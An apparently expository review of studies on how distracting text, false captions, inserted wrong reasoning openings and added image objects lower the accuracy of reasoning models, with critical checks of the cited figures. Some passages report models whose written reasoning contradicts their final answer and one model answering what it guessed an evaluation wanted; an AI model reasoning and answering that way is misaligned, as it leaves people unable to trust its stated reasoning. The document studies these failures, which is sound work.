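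Questions with one correct answer avoid this problem, because a stray remark can't make a correct option wrong. On multiple-choice questions in maths, chemistry, history and psychology, R1's accuracy changed by at most 4 points wherever the remark was placed, while V3's changed by up to 8. But the Llama model trained on R1's outputs changed its choices more often than the ordinary Llama in all eight comparisons. Many of those changes could be chance, because the model was less accurate even without the remark, and the researchers sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7 and didn't report rerunning the questions without the remark. That model learned to reason by imitation, so only the comparison of R1 with V3 is much evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning, and those two models may differ in other ways.

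Wang and colleagues also found a type of irrelevant text that may affect reasoning models because of their training. When they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between two answers, R1 became more likely to choose the later one. They suggest that the model treats whatever follows such a phrase as the more considered conclusion because long reasoning usually comes before the final answer in its training examples. V3 showed a similar preference, which the researchers attribute to training data the DeepSeek models share.

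## False captions and wrong reasoning steps

Unlike an irrelevant statement, a false one requires the solver to decide whether to believe it. Reasoning models often recognise useless reasoning when asked about it, yet continue from it when it appears in their own chain of thought. Training on corrupted examples reduces the harm, but it hasn't stopped a model's written reasoning from becoming less consistent with its answers.

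### When trusting the prompt is right

The false note in the baker's problem, that 24 and 18 make 44, concerns a sum the solver needs. If the note were right, using it would save a step, but the only way to check it is to add the numbers. Most statements in ordinary prompts are true, and a model that refused to rely on any of them would be of little use.

With a captioned picture, how far to trust the caption depends on how well the solver can see. Suppose a solver reads the picture correctly with probability *p* and the caption is right with probability *c*. If their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, then when the two disagree, the odds of the solver being right against the caption being right are

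*p*(1 − *c*) : *c*(1 − *p*)

Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, tested five open reasoning models. The models averaged about 56% on 3DSRBench, a set of questions about positions in space, and 96% on WhatsUp, an easier set. If 95% of ordinary captions are right, then when a caption conflicts with a model's own reading, the caption is about 15 times as likely to be right on 3DSRBench. On WhatsUp, the model's reading is slightly more likely to be right, by 1.3 to 1. A model that follows a caption on the harder questions may therefore be following a sensible rule, which fails here because every caption in the test is false.

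### Wrong captions and wrong opening thoughts

All five models come from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the eight sets of questions mostly ask simple things, such as how many chairs are in a picture or whether a lamp is above a table. Zhao and colleagues corrupted the questions in two ways. A *wrong caption* is a false sentence before the question, such as "This is an image with five chairs." For a *wrong thought*, the researchers wrote the opening sentences of the model's chain of thought, including the same false claim, and the model continued from there. A program usually picked the false answer at random from the wrong options.

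Both additions lowered accuracy substantially, although the paper charts the drops without giving exact figures. The drop from wrong thoughts varied more between models. On two of the harder sets, V*-Bench and MME-RealWorld-Lite, several models' scores nearly collapsed.

The content of the caption caused the harm, since the neutral caption "This is an image." left scores almost unchanged and a correct caption raised them a lot. Adding a disclaimer along the lines of "But I could be wrong" after the caption reduced both the harm from false captions and the benefit from correct ones. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models don't calibrate their decisions about whether to trust the text. But any reader who can't check a caption should give it less weight after such a warning, whether or not it is true. The result shows that the models often didn't check the caption against the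 picture, which is a different fault from misjudging how far to trust it.

The five models rarely chose "I'm not sure" when Zhao and colleagues added it as an option. They chose it for an average of 5.0% of the plain questions, 6.1% of those with a wrong caption and 4.0% of those with a wrong thought.

Exact figures are available for a separate test, in which the model has to draw a box around an object that a phrase describes. The score is the area that the model's box shares with the correct box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. The caption or thought mentions an object on the opposite side of the image from the right one. The average score fell by these percentages:

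| Model | Wrong caption | Wrong thought |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base model) | 6 | not tested |
| VLAA-Thinker | 6 | 22 |
| Vision-R1 | 13 | 11 |
| SpaceR | 39 | 80 |
| Video-R1 | 52 | 19 |

Three of the four reasoning models lost a larger share of their score than the base model did when given the wrong caption. The same three were also worse than the base model at finding objects when no text was added, so their training may have weakened their vision as well as their resistance to misleading text.

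The captions in this test aren't clearly false. In one example, the model has to find a girl in a pink shirt on the left, and the caption says the image "features an object on the right side", which is true of almost any photograph. Video-R1 drew a box over much of the right half, apparently because it used the caption as a hint about the girl's location.

Zhao and colleagues write that such additions would not affect people's performance, but they did not test people on the visual questions with and without false captions. The only people they recruited judged the models' outputs.

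### Reasoning that contradicts the answer

Some models reasoned their way to a wrong answer but then gave the right one. In one question, SpaceR had to locate some yellow apples. The wrong thought put them at the top, and SpaceR concluded in its reasoning that they were "located at the top". It then gave the correct answer, "bottom right".

Zhao and colleagues had another language model, Qwen3-32B, judge whether each chain's conclusion matched the final answer. With false captions, roughly 10–15% of outputs gave a correct answer that contradicted the reasoning. Contradictions were more common after wrong reasoning steps. Most wrong answers after a false caption were consistent with the reasoning, because the model accepted the caption and reasoned from it.

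People checked the judge on 600 outputs from two of the models, covering both plain questions and questions with wrong thoughts. They found that 29.2% of the outputs contradicted themselves, while the judge found 34.7%. Most readers rated about a fifth of the outputs that the judge called inconsistent (41 of 208) as consistent, so the published rates are probably somewhat too high.

The models that kept the most accuracy were also the most inconsistent, even on plain questions. One explanation is that their answers depend more on the image than on the written chain. Evidence from the five spatial sets supports this: replacing the chain with a short, empty remark changed accuracy by at most 2.3 points on four of them. SpaceR's answer about the apples counts as successful filtering when only accuracy is scored, but its reasoning gave the wrong location for them and would have misled anyone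 who relied on it.

### Stronger models

Zhao and colleagues also tested four closed models: OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. All four lost less accuracy than the open models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best. Their reasoning also matched their answers much more often. These scores exclude cases where a model refused or returned nothing.

The comparison is fairer for false captions than for wrong reasoning steps. Outsiders can't write the opening of a closed model's chain of thought, so the researchers put a false opening in the prompt and told the model to continue from it without starting a new answer. A model that followed the false opening was therefore also following an instruction.

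Gemini 2.5 Pro often noticed that a caption was false but did not always disregard it. In one picture, a cat sits beside its reflection, and the caption says there are two cats. Gemini identified the reflection, called the caption incorrect and answered 1. Another caption says that a picture of four bananas contains none. Gemini counted four, noted the contradiction, and reasoned that questions like this in AI evaluations often test whether a model accepts a premise. It then answered 0, misjudging what the questioner wanted.

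### Naming the distractor and still failing

An older experiment found a similar gap between recognising a distractor and ignoring it. In *Enhancing Robustness in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) added an on-topic but unneeded sentence to each of 500 school maths problems. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell from 77.8% to 55.2%. With standard prompting, which asks only for the answer, it fell from 29.4% to 18.5%.

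The researchers then asked the model whether each problem contained irrelevant information and, if so, what it was. Of the problems it had failed because of the irrelevant sentence, the model named that sentence in 76.3% with standard prompting and 70.3% with a chain of thought. Its best rate across all the problems was 74.9%. The model therefore named the sentence about as often in the problems it failed as in the whole set, which suggests that being able to name the sentence did little to help the model ignore it.

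The counts behind these percentages are puzzling. They include 304 failures with standard prompting, more than the 147 original problems the model solved at 29.4% accuracy. The 538 failures with a chain of thought exceed even the total number of problems. The counts may cover several runs. The question also told the model what to look for, which a solver doesn't know.

### Bad thoughts in a model's own reasoning

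Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested recognition and recovery on the same material. They used 2,064 questions in maths, science and programming, and four kinds of unhelpful thought. One question gives the values of a fifth-degree polynomial at 2 to 7 and asks for its value at 8, which is 3/56. These are the thoughts for that question:

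- **Uninformative:** rambling about working step by step, with no facts about the problem.
- **Irrelevant:** a solution to a different question, about photosynthesis.
- **Misdirecting:** a solution to a slightly altered question, which asks for the value of a third-degree polynomial at 6.
- **Incorrect:** an attempt at the right question that ends with 1/9.

In the recognition test, each model read a question and a thought, then judged whether the thought was useful. The main models were five sizes of R1-Distill, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, which learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They mostly recognised the first three kinds of unhelpful thought, and larger models did better. All of them did badly at recognising incorrect thoughts, and did worse at this than at solving the same questions from scratch.

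The test made recognition fairly easy because the instructions named the fault to look for, for example by asking whether the thought solved the given question or a different one. The score also counts only how often models rejected unhelpful thoughts, so a model that rejected everything would do well. But the models often accepted incorrect thoughts, so blanket rejection is unlikely as a general explanation.

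In the recovery test, Yang and colleagues put the same thoughts at the start of the model's own reasoning and let it continue. Every kind of thought lowered accuracy. Irrelevant, incorrect and full-length misdirecting thoughts were among the most harmful, even though the models had easily recognised the irrelevant ones. The models tended to keep reasoning about the topic of the inserted thought.

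When the researchers inserted only the first 10% of an irrelevant thought, larger models were more likely than smaller ones to continue with the wrong question. This happened in three model families, one of which, EXAONE Deep, had been trained with reinforcement learning. It also happened when the researchers prompted the models to re-evaluate their reasoning, and when they added "But wait, let me think again" after the inserted thought. Adding that phrase helped a lot with incorrect thoughts and full-length misdirecting ones, but accuracy stayed well below what the models achieved without an inserted thought.

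Models have a reason to rely on their own chain of thought more than on a user's text. In training, a chain of thought is almost always about the question the model has to answer, so continuing it is nearly always right. An inserted passage about photosynthesis breaks that pattern, and a larger model may have learned the pattern better. This would explain why models show a skill when they judge someone else's reasoning and not when they continue their own, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

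### Words that steer the next word

Models also misjudge the influence of single words. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) deleted one earlier word at a time from a chain of thought and checked whether the model's most likely next word changed. When it did, they showed the model the original passage and asked whether deleting that word would make a difference.

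Two Qwen models wrongly answered that a word had no influence in 31% to 80% of cases, depending on the model and the questions, and two Gemma models did so in 11% to 46%. People who reviewed 150 of the words one Qwen model had dismissed agreed that 87% were superfluous to the reasoning. That model was therefore usually right that the word was irrelevant, but wrong that it had no influence.

Many of these influences may be trivial. In the paper's main example, deleting "and" changes the most likely next word from "complete" to "significant", but their probabilities were already close, at 14.4% and 12.1%. A person couldn't reliably predict such a change either.

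To test whether this influence affects answers, Jiang and colleagues found the most influential word among those the model called irrelevant. They erased the stored data that lets later text draw on that word, then had the model answer again. This raised Qwen-3.5-4B's accuracy from 72.3% to 81.2% on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems behind many of the earlier tests. The four models' average gains across five sets of questions ranged from 1.1 to 3.9 points. When the researchers erased the most influential word without first asking the model whether it was irrelevant, Qwen-3.5-4B's GSM8K accuracy fell to 44.2%, probably because that word was often a number the solution needed.

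The model's judgement of relevance therefore contains information that the model doesn't use when it answers. The size of the gain is less certain. When answers were sampled five times on 300 of the problems, the improvement was 5.5 points instead of 8.9. Erasing every common function word, without any judgement from the model, gave an improvement of 3.4 points. The researchers also acknowledge that their instructions for judging relevance encouraged the model to call function words irrelevant.

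### Training on false captions

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO, which compares several attempts at each problem, to see whether practice with corrupted content would help. Nearly all the reward depended on the final answer. Each time a spatial or counting question came up, it had a 10% chance of appearing with each of four additions: a wrong caption, a correct caption, a wrong thought or a correct thought. Otherwise it appeared unchanged. The correct additions were included so that the model couldn't succeed by always rejecting the added text.

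After training, the model was almost as accurate with false captions as on plain questions, and its accuracy on plain questions did not fall. It improved less with wrong reasoning steps, although its training included those too. The researchers suggest that models can more easily ignore a caption than abandon reasoning they have already begun.

The gain doesn't show that the model got better at telling true captions from false ones. Captions in training were right only half the time, so by the formula above, a solver should trust its own reading whenever that reading is right more than half the time. The model could therefore earn much of the same reward by giving all captions less weight. In a published example, the trained model does something like this, describing the scene from scratch without mentioning the caption.

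As training went on, the chain of thought agreed with the final answer less often, even on plain questions, both with and without the corrupted examples. Zhao and colleagues then rewarded a correct answer only if the reasoning supported it, which, like RARE, required a second language model to assess each attempt. This kept the reasoning consistent with the answers, but combining it with the corrupted examples made training unstable and often led the model's output to collapse. The researchers think following the correct captions and thoughts was the easiest way for the model to earn the reward.

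Results also varied widely between runs that differed only in random seed, sometimes more than they varied with the choice of training data. The small differences between these training methods are therefore uncertain.

### Practising recovery from wrong openings

In *DenoiseRL*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) made recovering from wrong reasoning the main task in training. They had a weak model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, attempt 7,500 maths problems and kept its wrong solutions. The model in training had to continue from the opening of one of these solutions and reach the right answer. Its reward depended on the final answer, and it was updated only on the part it had written itself.

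The method sets the length of the opening separately for each problem. Let *r* be the share of the wrong solution that the model sees, and *a* the share of its 16 attempts that succeed. After each round, *r* changes by

0.2 × (*a* − 0.75)

and stays between 0 and 0.5. If all 16 attempts succeed, the opening grows by 5% of the wrong solution's length, and if only eight do, it shrinks by 5%. Once the length settles, a new problem takes the old one's place.

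In one problem, a school has between 150 and 200 students, and when one is absent, the rest divide equally into six sections. The task is to add up all possible enrolments. The wrong opening includes only 193 and 199, for a total of 392. The trained model starts again from the condition, lists all nine possibilities from 151 to 199, and correctly answers 1,575.

These are the average scores on four maths sets and one general reasoning set, in percent. DAPO is another reinforcement-learning method.

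| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 29.3 |
| GRPO | 39.6 | 43.0 |
| GRPO with correct openings | 36.6 | 39.6 |
| GRPO with wrong openings | 42.2 | 44.9 |
| DAPO | 39.8 | 42.8 |
| DAPO with wrong openings | 42.3 | 45.2 |

Wrong openings added 1.9 to 2.6 points, while correct ones lowered the scores. Most of the gain depended on adjusting the opening's length for each problem. On the smaller model, always showing 20% of the wrong solution gave only about half a point more than ordinary GRPO. Two other kinds of opening helped less. Random tokens, with their length adjusted in a similar way, added 0.9 points, and the model's own earlier mistakes added 1.1.

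These tests contain no wrong openings, so they show that the models got better at ordinary problems, but not whether they got better at recovering from mistakes. The training problems give more direct evidence of recovery. In a separate run with openings of fixed length, the weak model's mistakes lowered accuracy by 6.9 points on average over the run, but by 3.9 points towards the end. The model's own earlier mistakes lowered it by 14.9 points on average and 2.2 points towards the end.

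The trained model may also have learned to distrust openings in general, because every opening it saw came from a solution that ended in a wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues tried to avoid this kind of one-sided training. During training, the model's responses averaged 1,843 tokens, compared with 974 under ordinary GRPO. Xu and colleagues see the longer responses as a sign of more thorough reasoning, but the model could equally be rechecking work that was already right. Testing it on correct openings after training would help distinguish the two explanations.

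## Irrelevant objects and text in images

Researchers can add a distractor to a picture without changing the question. Developers have also built several reasoning models from one public vision-language model, so image tests can compare reasoning models with their base models, a comparison that Lee and colleagues' noise tests lacked. In the main study of this kind, an irrelevant label lowers reasoning models' scores by a few points more than it lowers their base models' scores, while blur and similar damage lowers both by about the same amount. The extra loss could be due to chance for some of the models, and a second study doesn't find it.

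### True details added to pictures

Sun and colleagues built Distract-Bench from 800 questions with images, taken from two sets of visual maths problems and a more general set, MMMU. People first made 100 examples by hand and explained how each distractor might mislead a model. For each remaining image, GPT-5.5 looked up three similar examples and wrote editing instructions, which the image generator GPT-Image2 carried out. People then checked every edited image and kept 506.

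Each distractor had to be true, easy to understand and unnecessary for the answer. GPT-5.5 also had to name a wrong answer that the distractor would suggest. In one example, three circles with radii 3, 2 and 1 touch each other, and the task is to find the area of the triangle joining their centres. Its sides are 5, 4 and 3, so the area is 6. The distractor is a 30° angle drawn inside the largest circle, between two lines that don't point at the other centres. A solver who mistakes it for an angle of the triangle gets ½ × 5 × 4 × sin 30° = 5.

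These distractors are closer to hard negatives than to everyday clutter. The instructions also specify bright red, bold lettering by default. A pupil who saw one angle marked in red on an exam would probably assume the examiner wanted them to use it.

### Reasoning models and their base models

The results on the 506 questions, in percent, were as follows:

| Model | Clean | With distractor | Drop (points) | Relative robustness |
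|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base) | 80.0 | 73.7 | 6.3 | 0.92 |
| MMR1 | 83.4 | 75.3 | 8.1 | 0.90 |
| MM-Eureka | 81.6 | 71.9 | 9.7 | 0.88 |
| R1-OneVision | 71.9 | 61.3 | 10.7 | 0.85 |
| Vision-R1 | 77.1 | 66.0 | 11.1 | 0.86 |
| OpenVLThinker | 82.2 | 69.4 | 12.8 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (base) | 84.8 | 83.6 | 1.2 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 85.0 | 81.0 | 4.0 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o | 76.7 | 69.2 | 7.5 | 0.90 |
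| GPT-5 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 3.6 | 0.96 |

When the distractor was added, the scores of all six open reasoning models fell more than those of the base models they came from. But MMR1 still scored higher than Qwen2.5-VL with the distractor in place, because it started higher.

Sun and colleagues give no margins of error for these drops. The two Qwen3-VL drops differ by 2.8 points, or 14 answers. Their other figures allow a rough check of whether chance could explain the difference, using only the questions that both versions answered correctly on the clean images. With the distractor, the thinking version alone went wrong on about 6.6% of these questions, and the base model alone on about 3.3%. If there are about 390 such questions, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0 to 6.5 points, so chance could just about explain it. By the same calculation, chance is unlikely to explain the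 extra losses of R1-OneVision and Vision-R1. OpenVLThinker's result is borderline, and those of MM-Eureka and MMR1 could easily be chance.

All six results point the same way, but five of them rely on the same two Qwen2.5-VL scores, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. If the base model happened to do well on the edited images, all five reasoning models would look worse by comparison.

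R1-OneVision's answers also seem to have changed for reasons other than distraction. After the distractor was added, it got wrong about 26% of the questions that it and its base model had both answered correctly. Its total score fell by only 15%, so it must have got a good number of other questions right only after the distractor was added. An irrelevant label shouldn't help, so small changes to an image probably switch this model's answers from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong. A second set of GPT-Image2 edits that add nothing, or only a neutral red label, would be a useful control.

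These comparisons also cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the reasoning models were trained with different mixtures of imitation, distillation from stronger models and reinforcement learning. MM-Eureka, whose developers describe their method as rule-based reinforcement learning, is one of the two models whose extra loss could easily be due to chance. R1-OneVision and Vision-R1, which have the clearest extra losses, scored below their base model even on clean images, so their training may have weakened something more basic than filtering.

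### Distraction compared with blur

Sun and colleagues also tested the open models on 14,956 questions from eight existing sets, using images with 20 kinds of visual corruption, including noise, blur, fog, compression and, at the extreme, a blank image. The drop in scores depended heavily on the task. Qwen2.5-VL's score fell from 81.8% to 54.0% on questions about charts, but only from 25.3% to 24.7% on one of the maths sets.

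On questions whose clean versions both models in a pair had answered correctly, the base model kept an average of 1.9 percentage points more of its answers than the reasoning model. Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 506 questions in Distract-Bench to make it fairer. The table shows how many more percentage points of its correct answers each base model kept than its reasoning version, so negative numbers mean the reasoning version kept more.

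| Reasoning model | Visual corruption | Distractor |
|---|---|---|
| R1-OneVision | 3.9 | 14.2 |
| MM-Eureka | −1.9 | 2.8 |
| MMR1 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Vision-R1 | −3.0 | 7.1 |
| OpenVLThinker | −1.9 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | −1.2 | 3.3 |
| Average | −0.3 | 5.9 |

Relative to its base model, every reasoning model did worse with distractors than with visual corruption, although the two figures are nearly equal for MMR1. This contrast is better evidence than the drops alone, because a reasoning model that was just worse at seeing, or less stable, should have fallen behind its base model in both tests, as R1-OneVision did.

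Sun and colleagues also make a weaker argument. They conclude that reasoning models inherit their resistance to visual corruption from their base models, partly because the two do well and badly on the same tests. Within the Qwen2.5-VL family, a reasoning model's relative robustness across the tests has an average correlation of 0.978 with its base model's. But the published figures give a correlation of about 0.985 between the two base models, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, neither of which came from the other. The pattern probably depends more on the tests than on the models, since any model needs a sharp image to read a chart.

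### When a model mentions the distractor

Sun and colleagues report that the distractor often enters the model's reasoning and leads it to a wrong answer. Between 33% and 68% of wrong answers mentioned the distractor, depending on the model, compared with 9% to 35% of right answers. The difference was largest for GPT-5, which mentioned the distractor in 53% of its wrong answers and 9% of its right ones.

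Many of these wrong answers probably had causes other than the distractor. The Qwen3-VL base model mentioned the distractor in 42 wrong answers, but it gave only about six more wrong answers than on the clean images. A model that can't find the answer may go through everything in the picture, including the red label.

As with the two base models in the opening section, models that mention the distractor more often don't necessarily lose more accuracy. Of the five reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-VL, MMR1 mentioned it most often, in 31.4% of its outputs, and lost the least accuracy. A more informative count would include only mentions on questions the model got right with the clean image and wrong with the edited one.

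In some of the published examples, the label does lead to a wrong answer. One question asks which of three waves has the highest amplitude, and the distractor labels wave C "highest frequency". MMR1 confused amplitude with frequency and chose C, although wave A is taller. The Qwen2.5-VL base model also chose C.

In another example, a chart of one night's sleep shows four complete cycles, and red arrows mark "5 REM periods". Six of the eight open models answered 5. Each cycle normally includes one period of REM sleep, so counting those periods is a sensible shortcut, but it gives the wrong answer here.

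In a third example, the distractor seems to change the correct answer. A graph shows a horizontal line, and the question is whether the function is even, meaning it takes the same value at *x* and −*x*. The intended answer is evidently yes. The distractor says that the function is defined only for *x* ≥ 0. With that restriction, the function has no value at −2 to compare with its value at 2, so it isn't even. All six reasoning models said no, while the Qwen2.5-VL base model ignored the restriction and said yes. The base model thus gets credit for missing a relevant fact. The human checkers let this question through, and it wouldn't take many like it to produce a gap of 14 answers.

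### Extra objects and figures

In *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025) varied the number and meaning of distractors separately. Their dataset, Idis, has two parts. One starts from 4,050 photographs, and the model has to classify the main object into one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or vehicle. The other starts from 3,152 visual maths problems.

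An image generator added one to four objects to each photograph. In a photograph of a bird, an added object could be a birdcage (*aligned* with the right answer), a tyre (*conflicting*, because it suggests a vehicle) or a television (*irrelevant*). For the maths problems, the researchers placed other figures in blank space to the right of the original diagram, so the additions couldn't cover anything the solver needed.

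Bae and colleagues tested four reasoning models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the photographs, accuracy fell as the number of objects grew, and conflicting objects did the most harm. Aligned objects did almost none, which is unsurprising because they hint at the answer, as a birdcage does when the answer is bird. In the maths problems, most of the loss came with the first added figure. Unrelated tables did more harm than extra geometric figures. This goes against the usual pattern in text, where distractors that resemble the problem do more harm. Bae and colleagues suggest that the tables may have done more harm because they looked so out of place.

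The size of the objects also affected accuracy. In a separate set of photographs, the researchers pasted in objects at three sizes. Accuracy was 1.6 to 4.6 points lower with large objects than with small ones, depending on the model.

Some of these errors may come from the wording of the question, which asks for the "main object". This is clear when a photograph contains one object, but less clear when a large tyre lies next to a small fish. In one such image, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking took the fish for a sea slug, reasoned that the tyre was more prominent, and answered "vehicle". Another image shows an insect on a flower along with a dog bed, a bowl, a tennis ball and a toy bone, and the model answered "dog". That is wrong, because the image contains no dog, but the model seems to have been answering a question about the whole scene.

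### Longer reasoning with text, but not with pictures

Extra text in the prompt made the models reason for longer, as it did in Gema and colleagues' counting task, but extra objects in the picture didn't. When Bae and colleagues sampled 64 answers for each photograph, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking used an average of 397 tokens with one added object and 361 with four. In the maths problems, the average length rose from 2,558 words with one added sentence to 3,181 with four.

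The model also wrote far more about the added sentences than about the added figures. It mentioned the sentences in 94.6% of its chains of thought when there was one and in 97.3% when there were four. It mentioned the figures in about a quarter of its chains, whether there was one or four. With four added sentences, more than a third of the words were in passages that mentioned them. Passages that mentioned an added sentence accounted for 89% of the extra length, or 41% if only the phrases that mention it count.

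Bae and colleagues suggest that the model processes an image roughly once but keeps returning to text. Once it has restated a distracting sentence, that sentence also becomes part of the reasoning it builds on. Attention measurements fit this account. About 2% of the model's attention went to the image while it wrote, and this share didn't rise as the number of added figures went from one to four. But the researchers acknowledge that the measurements don't capture visual information that has already spread to other parts of the model.

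The researchers conclude that a distractor's form matters more than its content. The experiment doesn't fully separate the two, because the text and picture distractors also differed in content. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the distracting sentences to sound like part of the problem, with extra angles, lengths or theorems, while the added figures were separate diagrams that the question never mentioned. The researchers also added handwritten formulas to the pictures, which lowered accuracy without lengthening the reasoning much. But these formulas were unrelated to the problem and didn't repeat the sentences from the prompt. A fairer test would compare the effect of the same sentence in the prompt and in the picture.

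For the photographs, the images with no distractors also differ in size from those with one. The originals are 224 by 224 pixels, and the edited versions are 1,024 by 1,024. In a separate test, larger versions of the same images led to shorter reasoning and, up to a point, higher accuracy. The difference in size could therefore hide some of the accuracy lost when the first object is added, as well as any increase in reasoning length. Comparisons between one and four objects aren't affected, because the edited images are all the same size.

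Longer answers to the same question were less accurate in Idis too, but the models may again have written more because they were stuck. When the prompt included a token limit, the open models wrote much longer chains of thought than usual, and their accuracy hardly changed. But Gemini 3 Flash, a closed model, scored lower with a high thinking budget than with a low one.

### Counting what the reasoning describes

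To find out what the models' reasoning focused on, Bae and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp list every visual attribute in each chain of thought and assign it to the target or a distractor. As they added objects, the total number of attributes stayed about the same, but a growing share described the distractors. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, accuracy on photographs with conflicting objects was above 97% when distractors made up less than 20% of the attributes, and close to zero when they made up more than half.

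This relationship is partly built into the measure. Under the instructions, category names such as "bird" and "dog" count as attributes whenever they appear in the text. A chain of thought that reaches the wrong answer "vehicle" and repeats the word will therefore have a high share of distractor attributes.

In a further experiment, the researchers let the model write its reasoning, then blocked the final answer from drawing directly on the words about the distractor. Accuracy rose, and it fell when they blocked the words about the target instead. This is some evidence that the answer depends on what the model has written. But if the blocked words include the name of the wrong category, the intervention partly just hides the model's conclusion. The experiment also doesn't explain why the model wrote about the distractor.

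Bae and colleagues then prompted the models to identify the main object and reason only from its features. This raised accuracy on their photographs by 0.5 to 1.2 points. The prompt also included a warning that the most eye-catching object might not be the main one, so some of the gain may come from making the question clearer.

A similar prompt was also tried on Waterbirds, a set of pictures that a model has to sort into water birds and land birds. In some pictures, the background suggests the wrong answer, as when a water bird appears over a meadow.

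| Model | Change, misleading background (points) | Change, typical background (points) | Change, all pictures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | +1.8 | +0.5 | +0.9 |
| Intern-S1-mini | +2.0 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | +4.0 | −1.5 | +0.3 |
| R1-OneVision | +3.3 | 0.0 | +1.0 |

The study's main text gives the gain as 1.8 to 4.0 points, but that range applies only to the misleading pictures. Two of the models got worse on the other pictures, where the background was a useful clue. Someone who couldn't see a bird clearly would be right to treat a lake behind it as evidence, though not proof, that it was a water bird.

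### Whether text distracts more than images

Liu, Chen and colleagues compared how unrelated images and distracting text affect models' answers to school science questions in *Is Your (Reasoning) Multimodal Language Model Vulnerable Toward Distractions?* (AAAI 2026). They added an image or a text hint to questions, sometimes alongside an image or hint that was already there. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and MM-Eureka, and the average for all 15 models with complete results.

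| Distractor | Average of 15 models | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MM-Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image added | −1.5 | −2.30 | −1.05 |
| Image inserted beside another | −0.3 | +6.60 | +6.62 |
| Hint added | −5.1 | −6.95 | −6.65 |
| Text inserted into a hint | −2.5 | −3.05 | −1.65 |

Text did more harm than images on average, but some of the text was false. One published example puts the claim that the Earth is flat before a question about a shiny object, and other hints contradict the question or point to a wrong answer. For VL-Rethinker, another reasoning model, contradictory and misleading hints lowered accuracy by about 3 points, while irrelevant hints lowered it by 1.3 points and remarks unrelated to the question had no effect. The text condition therefore mixes distraction with false or misleading content, whereas the images were landscapes, abstract art and everyday objects, which contained no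 claims.

The ranking also changed on a second dataset, RealWorldQA. Distracting text lowered Qwen2-VL's score by 5.1 points, and an unrelated image lowered it by 10.2. LLaVA's score fell by 2.1 and 8.6 points, and GPT-4o's by about 3 in both cases. The ranking may have changed because many of the science questions didn't need a picture, so the model could ignore any image that came with them. Whether text or images distract more probably depends on where the solver has to look for the answer.

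MM-Eureka's score fell slightly less than that of its base model, Qwen2.5-VL, in all three conditions that lowered both models' scores, the reverse of the result on Distract-Bench. The differences are at most 1.4 points, with about 2,000 questions per condition, so they are better evidence against a large difference than for a small advantage. An unrelated image shouldn't help, so the gains of more than 6 points from inserting one suggest that something other than the distractor differed between the two conditions.

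Telling models to ignore irrelevant content had mixed results. When an image was added, the instruction raised Qwen2-VL-2B's score from 63.3% to 73.8%. But the image hadn't lowered that model's score, so the instruction must have helped in some other way. It lowered the larger Qwen2-VL model's score by nearly 2 points.

### Whole images as distractors

In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed three models the picture they needed along with up to five others. The models had to answer with a single letter, without written reasoning. The researchers used 9,052 questions about properties such as size, position and number. For most of the question sets, they screened out extra images that could have supported an answer. The models have 7 to 8 billion parameters, and none is a reasoning model.

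Average accuracy fell by 3.7 points with one extra image and 13.3 points with five. To check whether the longer input caused the drop, Huynh and colleagues replaced the extra images with black rectangles of the same size. Five rectangles lowered accuracy by only 3.2 points, so about three quarters of the loss came from what the images showed.

The researchers argue that the models' main difficulty isn't finding the right picture. Qwen2.5-VL could usually pick it out, with 81.7% to 99.4% accuracy among six images, depending on the question set. Yet when the prompt named the right picture, the model recovered only 2.3 of the 13.1 points it had lost. That average hides very different results on the five sets of questions. These are the model's scores in percent, averaged over different orders of the answer options:

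| Question set | Right picture alone | Five extra images | Five extra, right one named |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR (size) | 87.7 | 67.7 | 79.3 |
| What'sUp | 97.1 | 74.1 | 85.5 |
| CV-Bench | 78.3 | 66.9 | 63.4 |
| MIMIC | 74.6 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| BLINK | 64.8 | 58.8 | 54.5 |

Telling the model which picture to use recovered about half the loss or more on the first two sets but lowered the score on the other three. On CV-Bench, it lowered the score from 74.1% to 66.4% even with only one extra image. This information shouldn't make the task harder, so the prompt's wording probably reduced accuracy somewhat. If so, the 2.3 points understate how much the model gains from knowing which picture to use. Removing the other images after the model had picked the right one restored its accuracy, so their presence interferes with the answer.

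### How the extra images reach the answer

Huynh and colleagues traced the interference in Qwen2.5-VL with *attention knockouts*, which stop one part of the input from drawing on another at chosen layers. They took 2,323 questions that the model answered correctly without extra images and incorrectly with five. They also took 4,118 that it answered correctly both times, to see what the knockouts would damage. In the middle layers (9 to 17 of the model's 28, counting from 0), the results were as follows:

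| Connection blocked | Errors repaired (%) | Right answers lost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra images to everything else | 56 | 5 |
| Extra images to all text after the images | 47 | 5 |
| Extra images to the final answer position | 3 | 2 |
| Each image to whatever precedes it | 10 | 57 |

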